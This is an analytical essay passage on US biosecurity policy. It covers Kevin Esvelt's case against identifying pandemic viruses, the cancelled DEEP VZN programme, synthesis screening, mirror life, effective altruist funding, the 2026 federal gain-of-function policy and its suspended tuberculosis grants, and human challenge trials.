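Estimates of laboratory accidents leave out the possibility that someone will use the research results as a weapon. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), raised this danger with a US House subcommittee in December 2021. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021), he asked the subcommittee to stop funding research that identifies viruses able to cause a pandemic, and to use the extra time to build defences.

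Esvelt has ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave $264,000 to his research group and $4 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit he co-founded, according to the grants listed with Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Biosecurity Workshop*. But his argument is about biology. He mentions machine learning once in the testimony, in a list of techniques that can generate new threats, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

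### Esvelt's case to Congress

Anyone who wanted to start a pandemic would have to know which virus could cause one and then obtain it. Esvelt argues that biotechnology has made viruses easier to obtain, so the main protection now is ignorance about which ones could cause a pandemic. Of the millions of viruses in nature, probably only a few hundred could, so an attacker who guessed would almost certainly guess wrong. Experiments that identify those few would remove this protection.

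He estimates that more than 5,000 people with doctorates could then use the information. About two million people earned a relevant doctorate over 30 years, and he assumes that one in twenty has suitable training and that one in twenty of those is skilled enough. Both fractions are guesses, and if each were one in a hundred, the total would be 200.

Esvelt next grants, for the sake of argument, that no laboratory would ever have an accident and that identifying dangerous viruses would let the world prevent every natural pandemic. He asks whether that would be worth giving thousands of people the power to start several pandemics at once. He thinks anyone who hesitates should already oppose the research, because its real benefits would be smaller and accidents do happen.

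The answer depends on how likely those people are to use the power, which Esvelt does not estimate. By his count, five pandemics since 1889 have killed more than a million people each, or about one every 26 years. If an attack would kill as many people as a natural pandemic, the ideal research programme would, on average, cause as many deaths as it prevented once the yearly chance of an attack reached 1 in 26. For a group of 5,000 people, that is a yearly chance of about 1 in 130,000 per person. If the research prevented only a tenth of natural pandemics, the chance per person would need to be only 1 in 1.3 million. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, but Esvelt's example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, shows that some people want to kill on this scale.

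Opponents can reply that somebody hostile will find these viruses eventually, so responsible scientists should find them first. Esvelt answers that small groups could not manage the search, since leading scientists have spent well over $100 million on it without finding a truly credible threat. Large states could manage it, but he thinks they have little use for a weapon that would also kill their own citizens. His argument about states is weaker. The Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons, so large states do not always see their interests as Esvelt does.

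He also denies that knowing about a virus in advance would speed up vaccine development. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, and most of the delay after that came from testing and production. He says advance knowledge would save time only if researchers were willing to run human challenge trials with many viruses that had never infected anyone. Although he asks Congress to stop certain experiments, he also says in passing in the same testimony that it is sensible to combine the first two phases of vaccine trials during a severe pandemic, which would speed up testing.

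Esvelt proposes adding any virus to the US list of select agents automatically after a single experimental result suggests that it could cause a pandemic. The rules for these agents bind private laboratories as well as those with federal grants. Once a listed virus was confirmed to be spreading, he would immediately lift all restrictions on it so that scientists could work on treatments. The restrictions would therefore apply while delay causes few deaths and end when it starts to cause many.

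Esvelt also objects that funding agencies, and the scientists they fund, review the security of their own projects. He calls this a conflict of interest and wants reviewers with security expertise. Outside reviewers would have less reason to approve a bad project, but they might also become as overcautious as critics say the FDA is. Esvelt would presumably reply that these reviewers would rarely have to decide, since he estimates that the experiments he wants to stop make up considerably less than 1% of virology.

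### Why published knowledge is different

Nobody can withdraw a published finding once people have copied it, whereas a company can withdraw a harmful drug and a laboratory can destroy a dangerous sample. The danger may also grow as techniques become cheaper and more people learn to use them. Thousands of people may be able to misuse a result in twenty years that only a few experts could misuse today.

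Better laboratory safety does not reduce the risk that someone will misuse published research. Ron Fouchier's airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff might prevent every accident, but the published paper would contain the same information. So even if his very low estimate of accident risk is right, it does not answer the argument from misuse. On this view, an experiment that answers its question without any accident may be more dangerous than a sloppy one that fails.

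Postponing an experiment is easier to reverse, because scientists can still do the work once good defences exist. In the meantime, people go without whatever good the knowledge would have done.

But no published finding can be made secret again, and most are harmless or useful. The argument justifies restriction only where a finding could help someone cause mass harm and defenders could not use it equally well to protect people. Someone has to judge this before anyone knows the result. The H5N1 case suggests how difficult that is, since the government's advisers first wanted details withheld and both papers later appeared.

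### The campaign against DEEP VZN

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, launched DEEP VZN (Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses), a $125 million programme to look for unknown animal viruses that might infect people. It followed a decade-long programme called PREDICT. The agency said DEEP VZN would help the world detect and prevent future biological threats. Esvelt and other biosecurity experts feared that collecting the viruses would cause outbreaks or that the results would guide an attacker.

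In December 2021, the month of Esvelt's testimony, two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's head, Samantha Power, to close DEEP VZN. Power promised a review. In July 2023 USAID quietly told Senate aides that it was ending the programme, and the decision became public that September, according to BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite a pandemic*. The agency attributed the decision to "the relative risks and impact of our programming".

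Effective altruists counted the cancellation as a success. Scene Wiki's *USAID*, an archive of Scott Alexander's blog, records that he passed on a list of the movement's achievements in 2023 that included helping to persuade USAID to cancel the study. Partial credit is fair, because senators from both parties also opposed the study. Jim Risch, a Republican senator, says in *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program* that he held all its funding because USAID lacked the controls to keep the viruses safe. He also objected that a development agency had no business hunting viruses.

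It is hard to say how much danger the cancellation averted. DEEP VZN had received about 10% of its promised money and did not yet have permission to begin field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. The programme would also have trained people in 12 countries to collect and analyse viruses safely, which helps with spotting outbreaks. In 2021 Esvelt had suggested moving such money from laboratory experiments to early warning, so closing the programme went further than his proposal.

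DEEP VZN aimed to find natural viruses, so it was not gain-of-function research in the narrow sense. Its opponents worried about what the work might release or reveal, whether or not anyone had altered a virus. This makes their position more coherent than a simple dislike of genetic engineering, but they also object to more research than the phrase "gain of function" suggests.

Opposing government funding for virus hunting is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it first appears, because a libertarian can oppose a government programme without wanting to forbid anything. A critic of the FDA has more to explain when asking the state to stop people from doing research with their own money.

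### Synthesis screening

Compulsory synthesis screening, a restriction of that kind, would require companies that make DNA to order to check each order and customer for signs of danger. When Esvelt testified, members of an industry group already did this voluntarily and at their own expense, but not every company had joined. He asked Congress to require every provider to meet or exceed the group's standard. California's legislature had passed a bill that would have bound both DNA providers and the makers of synthesis machines, but the governor vetoed it, saying the rules should be federal.

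Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, still supports this idea. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) for biosecurity grants lists advocacy for enforceable screening and for laws that make companies verify their customers, in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere.

Screening is less of a burden than drug approval because a company can fill an ordinary order as soon as it passes the check. Most customers don't have to prove that their work is valuable. Screening can still cause delays and false alarms, and customers may not want to reveal what they are working on. Esvelt recommends SecureDNA, a project developing automated checks that don't disclose orders or trade secrets.

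A critic of the FDA could support this rule and remain fairly consistent, because it targets the rare order that threatens other people. It is more like a background check than a licence to innovate. It also shows that restricting access to dangerous materials doesn't require stopping the research that uses them.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Esvelt and some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked that nobody create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would not be exceptionally dangerous.

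Coefficient Giving, an effective altruist funder, has since helped spread the warning by supporting the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists together to coordinate a response. It also invites proposals for international talks on keeping mirror life "out of reach". It has not settled on a particular law. A moratorium among scientists, a condition on research grants and a criminal ban would all serve this purpose, but some are much more coercive than others.

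Coefficient Giving's (2026) Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the 2026 grants is good evidence that the movement's concern about biology does not depend on AI. The post describes how AI might help people make biological weapons, and then "separately" gives mirror bacteria as a catastrophe that well-meaning scientists could cause. The warning about mirror bacteria would make sense in a world without advanced AI.

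It also puts the burden of proof on the innovator, as the FDA does. A critic of the agency can defend treating the two cases differently on the grounds that no patient is waiting for a mirror bacterium, while its harm might spread without limit. That defence depends on biologists being right about the harm, and nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question.

### Cleaner air and better masks

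Much of what the movement wants is preparation for pandemics rather than restriction. Esvelt would read the genetic material in wastewater at all 328 US ports of entry, which can reveal any fast-growing infection, including one nobody has seen before. (He puts the price at "a few hundred billion dollars per year", probably a slip for million.) He would also give essential workers comfortable, highly protective respirators, which he thinks would let the country keep food, water, electricity and hospitals going through a pandemic that killed 30% of the people it infected.

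Coefficient Giving has similar priorities. It funds ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for critical infrastructure workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops ways to disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light and vapours. It invites proposals for cheap air filters made from household textiles and for devices that measure how well a respirator works. It aims to cut the number of germs people breathe in at least tenfold, and preferably by much more.

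Defences such as air filters suit people who don't want scientists to identify the next pandemic virus. A vaccine has to match its target, but a good filter catches airborne particles whichever germ they carry, so defenders can prepare without first producing the knowledge an attacker would need. Filters would also help against natural pandemics and seasonal flu, so the money would not be wasted if nobody released an engineered virus.

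Someone can favour all this and still think governments should leave both drug makers and virologists alone. Only some of the proposals conflict with a general dislike of regulation.

| Proposal | Who asked for it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop federal funding for identifying pandemic-capable viruses | Esvelt, 2021 | Withdrawing public money |
| Control any virus that an experiment suggests could cause a pandemic | Esvelt, 2021 | Legal restriction |
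| Make synthesis screening compulsory | Esvelt, 2021; Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Legal restriction |
| Keep mirror life out of reach | 38 scientists, 2024; Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Restriction, in a form still undecided |
| Watch for new infections in wastewater | Esvelt, 2021 | Investment |
| Provide better respirators | Esvelt, 2021; Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Investment |
| Clean indoor air | Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Investment |

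The 2026 request does not mention gain-of-function research. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a page describing the whole fund, does list oversight of "dual-use" research, meaning work that could be used for harm as well as good. So the funder is still interested in the subject, but a ban on risky virology is at most a small part of what it now pays for.

### Where the money goes

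Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. It began working on biosecurity at about the same time, five years before COVID-19. Both causes came out of a wider search for ways to reduce global catastrophic risks, which Open Philanthropy described in an early progress report. This counts against the suspicion that the movement took up pathogens later to make its views on AI look respectable.

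AI has received much more money, however. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures:

| Year | AI: technical safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for more than $1 billion | more than $150 million so far |

AI received between five and six times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. Both budgets slightly more than doubled. The 2026 figures don't give a reliable ratio, because one is a full-year forecast and the other covers only part of the year. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million to AI, more than twice its biosecurity total for the year up to then.

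It directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its chief executive, Berger (2026), so biosecurity's share was no more than about 6%. More than $200 million of the total came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the rest. These figures therefore mainly reflect the priorities of one foundation and its advisers. Many effective altruists and most rationalists have no say in those priorities.

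The gap probably means that the organisation considers AI the more urgent problem. It says it is spending faster because AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. But the size of a grant depends on costs as well as priorities. AI safety researchers need expensive computing, and they earn high salaries because AI companies want to hire them. A team that drafts a law on synthesis screening needs neither. The AI column also omits some spending on AI policy, and part of the biosecurity money goes to stopping people from using AI to make weapons. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that some AI safety grants are not public, so outsiders can't fully check the totals.

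Biosecurity received at least $245 million between 2024 and some point in 2026. That is too much to spend on respirators, air disinfection and research fellowships just to have a better argument about AI. People are also moving between the fields. Ajeya Cotra, who is best known for forecasting AI, suggests in *Ajeya's Quick takes* that a number of generalists in effective altruism should probably leave AI safety for biosecurity.

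But the money is much weaker evidence about why the movement supports restrictions. It shows that the movement takes pandemics seriously for their own sake, but someone could do that and still support limits on virology only because they set a useful precedent for AI. Esvelt's testimony and the warnings about mirror life are better evidence, because both call for restrictions on biological grounds. The two causes have also grown closer since 2021. The 2026 request says that work on dangerous technologies will more commonly concern AI than mirror life, so it will be harder to tell concern about biology from concern about AI.

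### Disagreement over a ban

Some of the strongest objections to a ban come from inside the movement. An official who helps a US government agency oversee risky research wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post on communicating about biosecurity policy. The official often heard effective altruists say that governments should just ban gain-of-function research, but thought that stopping all research on enhanced pathogens would do more harm than good. A law would have to define the research, and someone would have to enforce it. The official wanted oversight that keeps the risk low but lets useful work continue.

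The post also warned about hostile language. Scientists had received death threats, and some institutions avoided putting things in writing in case Congress called them to testify. Biosafety staff had spent years persuading researchers to report worrying experimental results, and they feared that public attacks were destroying the trust they had built. If they were right, a careless campaign for safety could make accidents harder to detect.

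Several readers agreed, and one added that badly informed rules would fail for practical reasons. They might become obsolete as science advanced, restrict research that nobody meant to stop, or draw attention to the experiments most useful to an attacker. In a comment collected under *Biosecurity at Open Phil*, the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work welcomed the call for humility and said that effective altruists often lack important context.

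Others thought the post gave the professionals too much credit. One reader pointed out that a radical ban could be right even if its supporters know less about the field than its opponents. Another argued that scientists are unreliable judges of a ban because they want to continue their work and may not be experts in risk. As an example, this reader criticised a paper by virologists that repeatedly said there was no evidence for a laboratory origin of COVID-19. The reader thought a natural origin slightly more likely but considered that claim wrong.

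Specialists who reject a general ban propose other ways to reduce the danger. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund, and two co-authors proposed making laboratories buy liability insurance or pay a charge for the risk. Esvelt's objection would still apply, because a laboratory that had paid could publish a finding that nobody could take back.

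## How the United States restricts gain-of-function research

No US law forbids gain-of-function research as such. The federal government controls it mainly by choosing which experiments to fund, and it has changed its conditions four times since it first paused some of this funding in 2014.

### From the 2014 pause to the 2024 policy

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered work that would make these viruses more harmful or help them spread between mammals through respiratory droplets, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) linked the decision to recent accidents at government laboratories. Newsday's *White House halts funding for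 flu virus experiments* reported that officials also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily.

A month earlier, the government had issued separate rules for dual-use research at universities. They covered only 15 agents, and SARS and MERS were not on the list, as Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) noted. A list makes it clear to scientists which agents are covered, but it can leave out a dangerous virus.

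In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review of proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens. Klotz and Koblentz thought its principles were reasonable but its process needed strengthening. Only three projects had entered the review by around 2023, and it did not cover research without federal funding. When Boston University was criticized in 2022 for a virus study, its officials said the rules did not apply because the study had no federal funding, according to *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

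Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that the government's biosecurity advisers began discussing reforms in January 2020, then put them aside to work on the pandemic. COVID-19 kills a far smaller share of patients than Ebola does, but it spread so easily that it devastated the world. The advisers therefore proposed reviewing work on pathogens with low fatality rates too (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

The policy that followed in May 2024 merged the earlier rules and required special review for more experiments, but it was narrower than a version the White House had proposed the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, who had spent a decade asking for tighter control, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but was disappointed that the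 public would learn so little about the risky projects. COGR, an association of research universities, warned of "substantial new burdens" on scientists and administrators.

### The 2025 order and the suspended projects

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to stop paying for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, to suspend it elsewhere, and to replace the 2024 policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop studies with little risk and large benefits.

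NIH told grant holders two days later to check their own work for anything the order might cover. In June NIH announced that it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend the rest. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had also sent the White House a list of another 172 awards for possible suspension.

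Twelve of the tuberculosis projects were suspended under a clause about making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Treatment Action Group says most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, survives treatment or hides from the immune system, and that some tried to weaken it. NIH's own reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe. Memoli overruled them, according to a Washington Post report that the group cites. The group advocates for this research, so its account of the science may be too favorable, but the overruling is hard to explain as a technical disagreement when the specialists disagreed with him.

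Forty scientific and biosafety organisations wrote to NIH's director that month. In their letter, ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, called the suspended work "long recognized as essential to public health".

The replacement policy was due before the end of 2025, but it is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. By then, 40 of the projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use a pathogen directly.

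### What the 2026 policy forbids

The policy bars federal money for research on a biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- disrupting the immune response to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
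- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Earlier rules applied to listed agents or to those that might cause a pandemic. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from relying on a list to considering the possible consequences of the research. Under the new policy, a "biological agent" is any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, which would include bread mould.

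Most of the narrowing therefore has to come from a second requirement, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. Government defines these as substantial harm to a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system no longer works properly, and lost trade in an important farm commodity. Harm to tourism, hunting and fishing can also count towards these consequences, as can an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is itself dangerous.

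This threshold is far below ruin. A disease that closed export markets for a season would be expensive, but farmers would recover, so the ruin version of the tail-risk principle would call for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Someone who supports the policy because a laboratory might end civilisation therefore supports a rule that also covers much smaller disasters.

The first test requires a "substantial risk" that an experiment will produce one of the seven outcomes, but the second requires only that serious harm "could" follow. This makes sense for a virus like Ron Fouchier's, because if the experiment is likely to produce a virus that spreads more easily, a small chance of escape may justify stopping it. But for a bacterium that spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, the word "could" gives a reviewer very little help.

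A footnote complicates the ban further. It says that some research will contribute to vaccines and treatments, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. Yet the policy opens by saying that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance". If the weighing helps decide whether a project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, the apparent ban depends partly on whether a project's benefits outweigh its possible harm. Depending on how strict they are, reviewers could use the footnote to approve many projects or ignore it.

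The last item on the list partly addresses Fouchier's complaint that critics worry about altered viruses more than natural ones. Federal grants can no longer be used to recreate the 1918 influenza virus, even though this would not require enhancing it. The ban does not by itself cover ordinary work on samples that laboratories already hold.

### From application to grant

A scientist who wants a federal life-science grant must first decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, or "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes. The scientist attests to the answer in writing, and a university official certifies the application. The government does not fund dangerous projects, but it can fund potential ones if reviewers are satisfied that they will not become dangerous.

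For a potential case, the scientist and a university committee write a first analysis of risks and benefits before applying. The committee must have at least five people who know the field and have no stake in the project. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it cannot produce a forbidden result. Better locks and training alone are not enough because, under the policy, the plan is not a way to let dangerous work go ahead.

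The file then goes to a single review body for the whole government. Its members are to include microbiologists, doctors, ethicists and specialists in security and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. They should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Agencies can ask for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, in a declared public health or agricultural emergency or when national security is at stake. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

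Funding agencies will no longer be the only judges of the projects they want to fund, which meets one of Kevin Esvelt's main demands. The faster review for emergencies resembles the exception he proposed.

After a project is approved, the university committee must review it again at least once a year. If an experiment unexpectedly starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

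Most projects will never reach the review body, because their scientists will attest that the rules do not apply. The body may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. If each of the roughly 11,000 applications that NIH funded in 2022 had included a negative attestation, the body could have audited at most 2,750, or about 11 every working day. The policy sets no minimum, so the actual number could be close to zero.

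A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The penalty can apply to failing to recognise an unexpected danger as well as to lying about it. Grant agreements must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who get its money by deception.

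### Private and computational research

A company that takes no federal money can do the same experiments without asking the review body. The policy "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt similar checks and warns that refusing may affect their chances of federal funding later, but this gives companies that don't want federal funding no reason to comply. The select-agent rules still apply to private laboratories, but they cover only the agents on a list. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need "additional statutory action", meaning a new law from Congress. The 2025 order had already raised the problem of private funding, but more than a year later the policy commits only to having a working group explore the options.

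Universities have less freedom than private companies because nearly all universities that do this research also receive federal grants. They must identify any risky projects that other funders pay for and report them each year to their main federal funder. Boston University could still say that a privately funded study was outside the ban, but it would have to report the study to the government.

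A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the agency's biosafety rules to all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects NIH does not fund. The policy would govern how laboratories work but would not limit which experiments they may do. The public could comment on the draft until October 19.

The rules mostly exempt computer work. Scientists may use federal money to build models or design new biological agents on a computer, unless the project involves a country or institution of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes making the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor developments in AI and biology but has not called for a ban.

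This exemption makes sense if the concern is mainly laboratory accidents, since computational research can't infect anyone. It fits poorly with Esvelt's argument about published knowledge, because the policy recognises information hazards but exempts most of the computational research that might create them.

Other rules have come closer to his proposals. In October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers objected that the ban defeats the network's purpose. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government also had a national policy on synthesis screening by November, with procurement deadlines that research organisations must prepare for.

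### Missing guidance

The policy leaves many details to each agency's guidance, and its deadlines are confusing. One passage gives departments 180 days to issue guidance, while another gives funding agencies 120 days to issue it to research institutions. News reports also count from different dates. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November, 120 days after July 20, as the policy's expected start. Science reported that the review body was expected by October 26, 90 days after July 28.

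| Task | Time allowed | Counting from July 20 | Counting from July 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the review body | 90 days | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
| Issue guidance to research institutions | 120 days | November 17, 2026 | November 25, 2026 |
| Issue guidance, under the longer deadline | 180 days | January 16, 2027 | January 24, 2027 |
| Set up university committees | 180 days | January 16, 2027 | January 24, 2027 |

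By early December 2026, the 90-day and 120-day deadlines had passed on either count, with no sign of NIH's guidance or the review body. An agency could have set up the body without announcing it, but scientists could not use it without instructions.

The delay matters because it prolongs the suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the paused projects must wait for the agency to set its requirements before they can enter the new review, which may take another 90 days. Some of the tuberculosis projects had by then been on hold for more than 16 months, and nobody had decided whether they were dangerous.

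### Scientists' reactions

The U.S. Government says in its announcement that the policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard". NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

Lipsitch has more reason than most to welcome a ban, but he was much less enthusiastic than he had been in 2024. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that he thinks the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Under the same text, officials could approve a favoured project by pointing to its possible benefits and deciding that the risk was not "substantial", or stop almost any study of drug resistance to avoid criticism.

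Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that the policy seems "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. She also points out that scientists often do experiments because they can't predict the results. The policy gives them some protection by defining "potential" to exclude results that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. But an auditor may later disagree with a scientist about which results were highly unlikely.

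ASM (2026) says it supports strong oversight but objects that the definitions are broad, the penalty is high, and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous. That line determines whether a project is banned or only reviewed. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. The society represents the people whose grants are at stake, so its opposition is unsurprising. Lipsitch's doubts carry more weight because he has argued against the interests of much of his field for years.

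### The same faults as the FDA

These complaints should be familiar to critics of the FDA. The policy is vague and its review process is late. Like drug reviewers, members of the new body will be blamed more for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful, because patients would not find out if a blocked study would have led to a better tuberculosis drug.

Tuberculosis killed 1.3 million people in the year before the suspensions, according to Treatment Action Group. If stopping about 20 projects has a one in a thousand chance of causing a one-year delay to a treatment that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the expected loss is 130 lives. The probability is a guess, and most basic research never leads to a treatment, but critics of the FDA use the same kind of calculation to count the invisible graveyard.

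The penalty gives universities a reason to be even more cautious than the government. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal life-science money, and one of its scientists wants to apply for a grant worth $2.5 million over five years. If officials later decided that the university had broken the rules and imposed the maximum penalty, it would lose $1 billion. Considering only the money, the university should block the application unless the chance of that penalty is below 1 in 400. Officials may never punish a whole university so harshly for an honest mistake, but university lawyers can't be sure of that until officials publish guidance.

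Much of the resulting restriction would go unrecorded, because the review body will report on the projects it considers but nobody will report on the applications that scientists decided not to write. The FDA's misread rule on strep A had a similar effect. The 2026 policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, but that assurance will do little good if universities read the rest of the document more cautiously than intended.

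The FDA's system is better in one respect, because drug companies know which studies they need to run and the agency publishes long explanations of what counts as good evidence. Scientists with suspended grants have had no comparable instructions. But the FDA can forbid a sale, whereas the gain-of-function policy only withholds public money, so a libertarian could accept the policy and still oppose a law against private research.

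### Whether over-restriction is worth the price

Supporters can answer that some mistakes are worth making when the worst case is a pandemic. Lipsitch said that the destruction a new virus can cause is "no longer abstract", according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (2022). Postponing an experiment is also far easier to reverse than a pandemic, so it can be reasonable to want a lenient regulator for drugs and a strict one for viruses.

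There is also a case for broad wording. The 2014 university rules were precise and left out SARS and MERS. Policy seldom moves as fast as science, as the biosecurity specialist Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee, so oversight has to be flexible.

The amount of over-restriction this justifies depends on the size of the risk. Lynn Klotz's estimates for bird flu research were 109 or 8,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Suppose that the only way to stop one such laboratory for a year was to suspend the tuberculosis projects as well, which would cause 130 expected deaths. Stopping both would prevent more than 60 times as many deaths as it caused under the higher estimate, but would cause slightly more than it prevented under the lower one, even before counting any benefit from the bird flu research.

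But the government does not have to accept that trade-off. It could release the tuberculosis grants now and keep every restriction on influenza research. The risk of a pandemic supports caution about experiments that might plausibly start one, including many that will turn out to be harmless. It does not justify suspending a study of antibodies or making scientists wait for a review body that does not yet seem to exist.

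Restricting research too much can even make a disaster more likely. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the policy will leave the country less prepared for natural outbreaks. Severe penalties may also discourage scientists from looking closely at a surprising result, because they would have to stop work and report it within a day if they recognised it. The policy tries to prevent this by punishing those who fail to report, but an auditor can't easily prove that a scientist deliberately overlooked a result.

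A critic of the FDA who supports limits on virology therefore has good reason to ask for a better rule than this one. The new rule could list the properties that make a pandemic possible, such as efficient spread between people, and leave other research to ordinary safety rules. Esvelt's proposal was narrower in this way, since it covered only viruses that might cause a pandemic. The new rule could also let a suspended project resume automatically if reviewers missed their deadline, unless they had found a specific danger.

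## Biological and medical cases that test the principle

Ordinary drugs and pandemic viruses are easy cases for the tail-risk principle, but many medical products and experiments fall between them. Some medicines harm people who never took them, and some pathogen research has almost no chance of starting a pandemic. The expected-value, external-harm and ruin versions of the principle often lead to different conclusions about such cases, so people's opinions about them reveal more about which version they hold.

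### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial of a vaccine, researchers vaccinate some volunteers, give the others a placebo, and then expose all of them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, they wait for participants to catch it by chance, so they need many more people. If exposure infects half the unvaccinated volunteers, a placebo group of 50 produces about 25 infections. If only 1% of unvaccinated people would catch the disease during an ordinary trial, the placebo group needs about 2,500 people to produce the same number.

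*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed such trials for COVID-19 in 2020. Its co-author Marc Lipsitch had already spent years campaigning for limits on gain-of-function research. The volunteers would be healthy, aged 20 to 45, and likely to catch the virus anyway because it was spreading where they lived. 1Day Sooner, the volunteers' group that Morrison runs, began that year as a campaign for these trials. Tens of thousands of people told the group they were willing to take part, and more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed its open letter to the director of NIH.

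The British government commissioned a challenge programme in early 2020, according to the *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. But researchers did not infect the first volunteers until March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating the public. The study recruited 36 adults aged 18 to 30 with no known history of the virus. Two developed antibodies before exposure and were left out of the main analysis. Of the remaining 34, 18 became infected.

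In a second study, *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (2024), Jackson, Marshall and colleagues tried to infect 36 people who had already had COVID-19. Five had brief infections, but nobody developed a lasting one, even at the highest dose, and nobody had a serious adverse event. Fourteen later caught omicron outside the study, so Jackson and colleagues concluded that future trials would need a newer strain.

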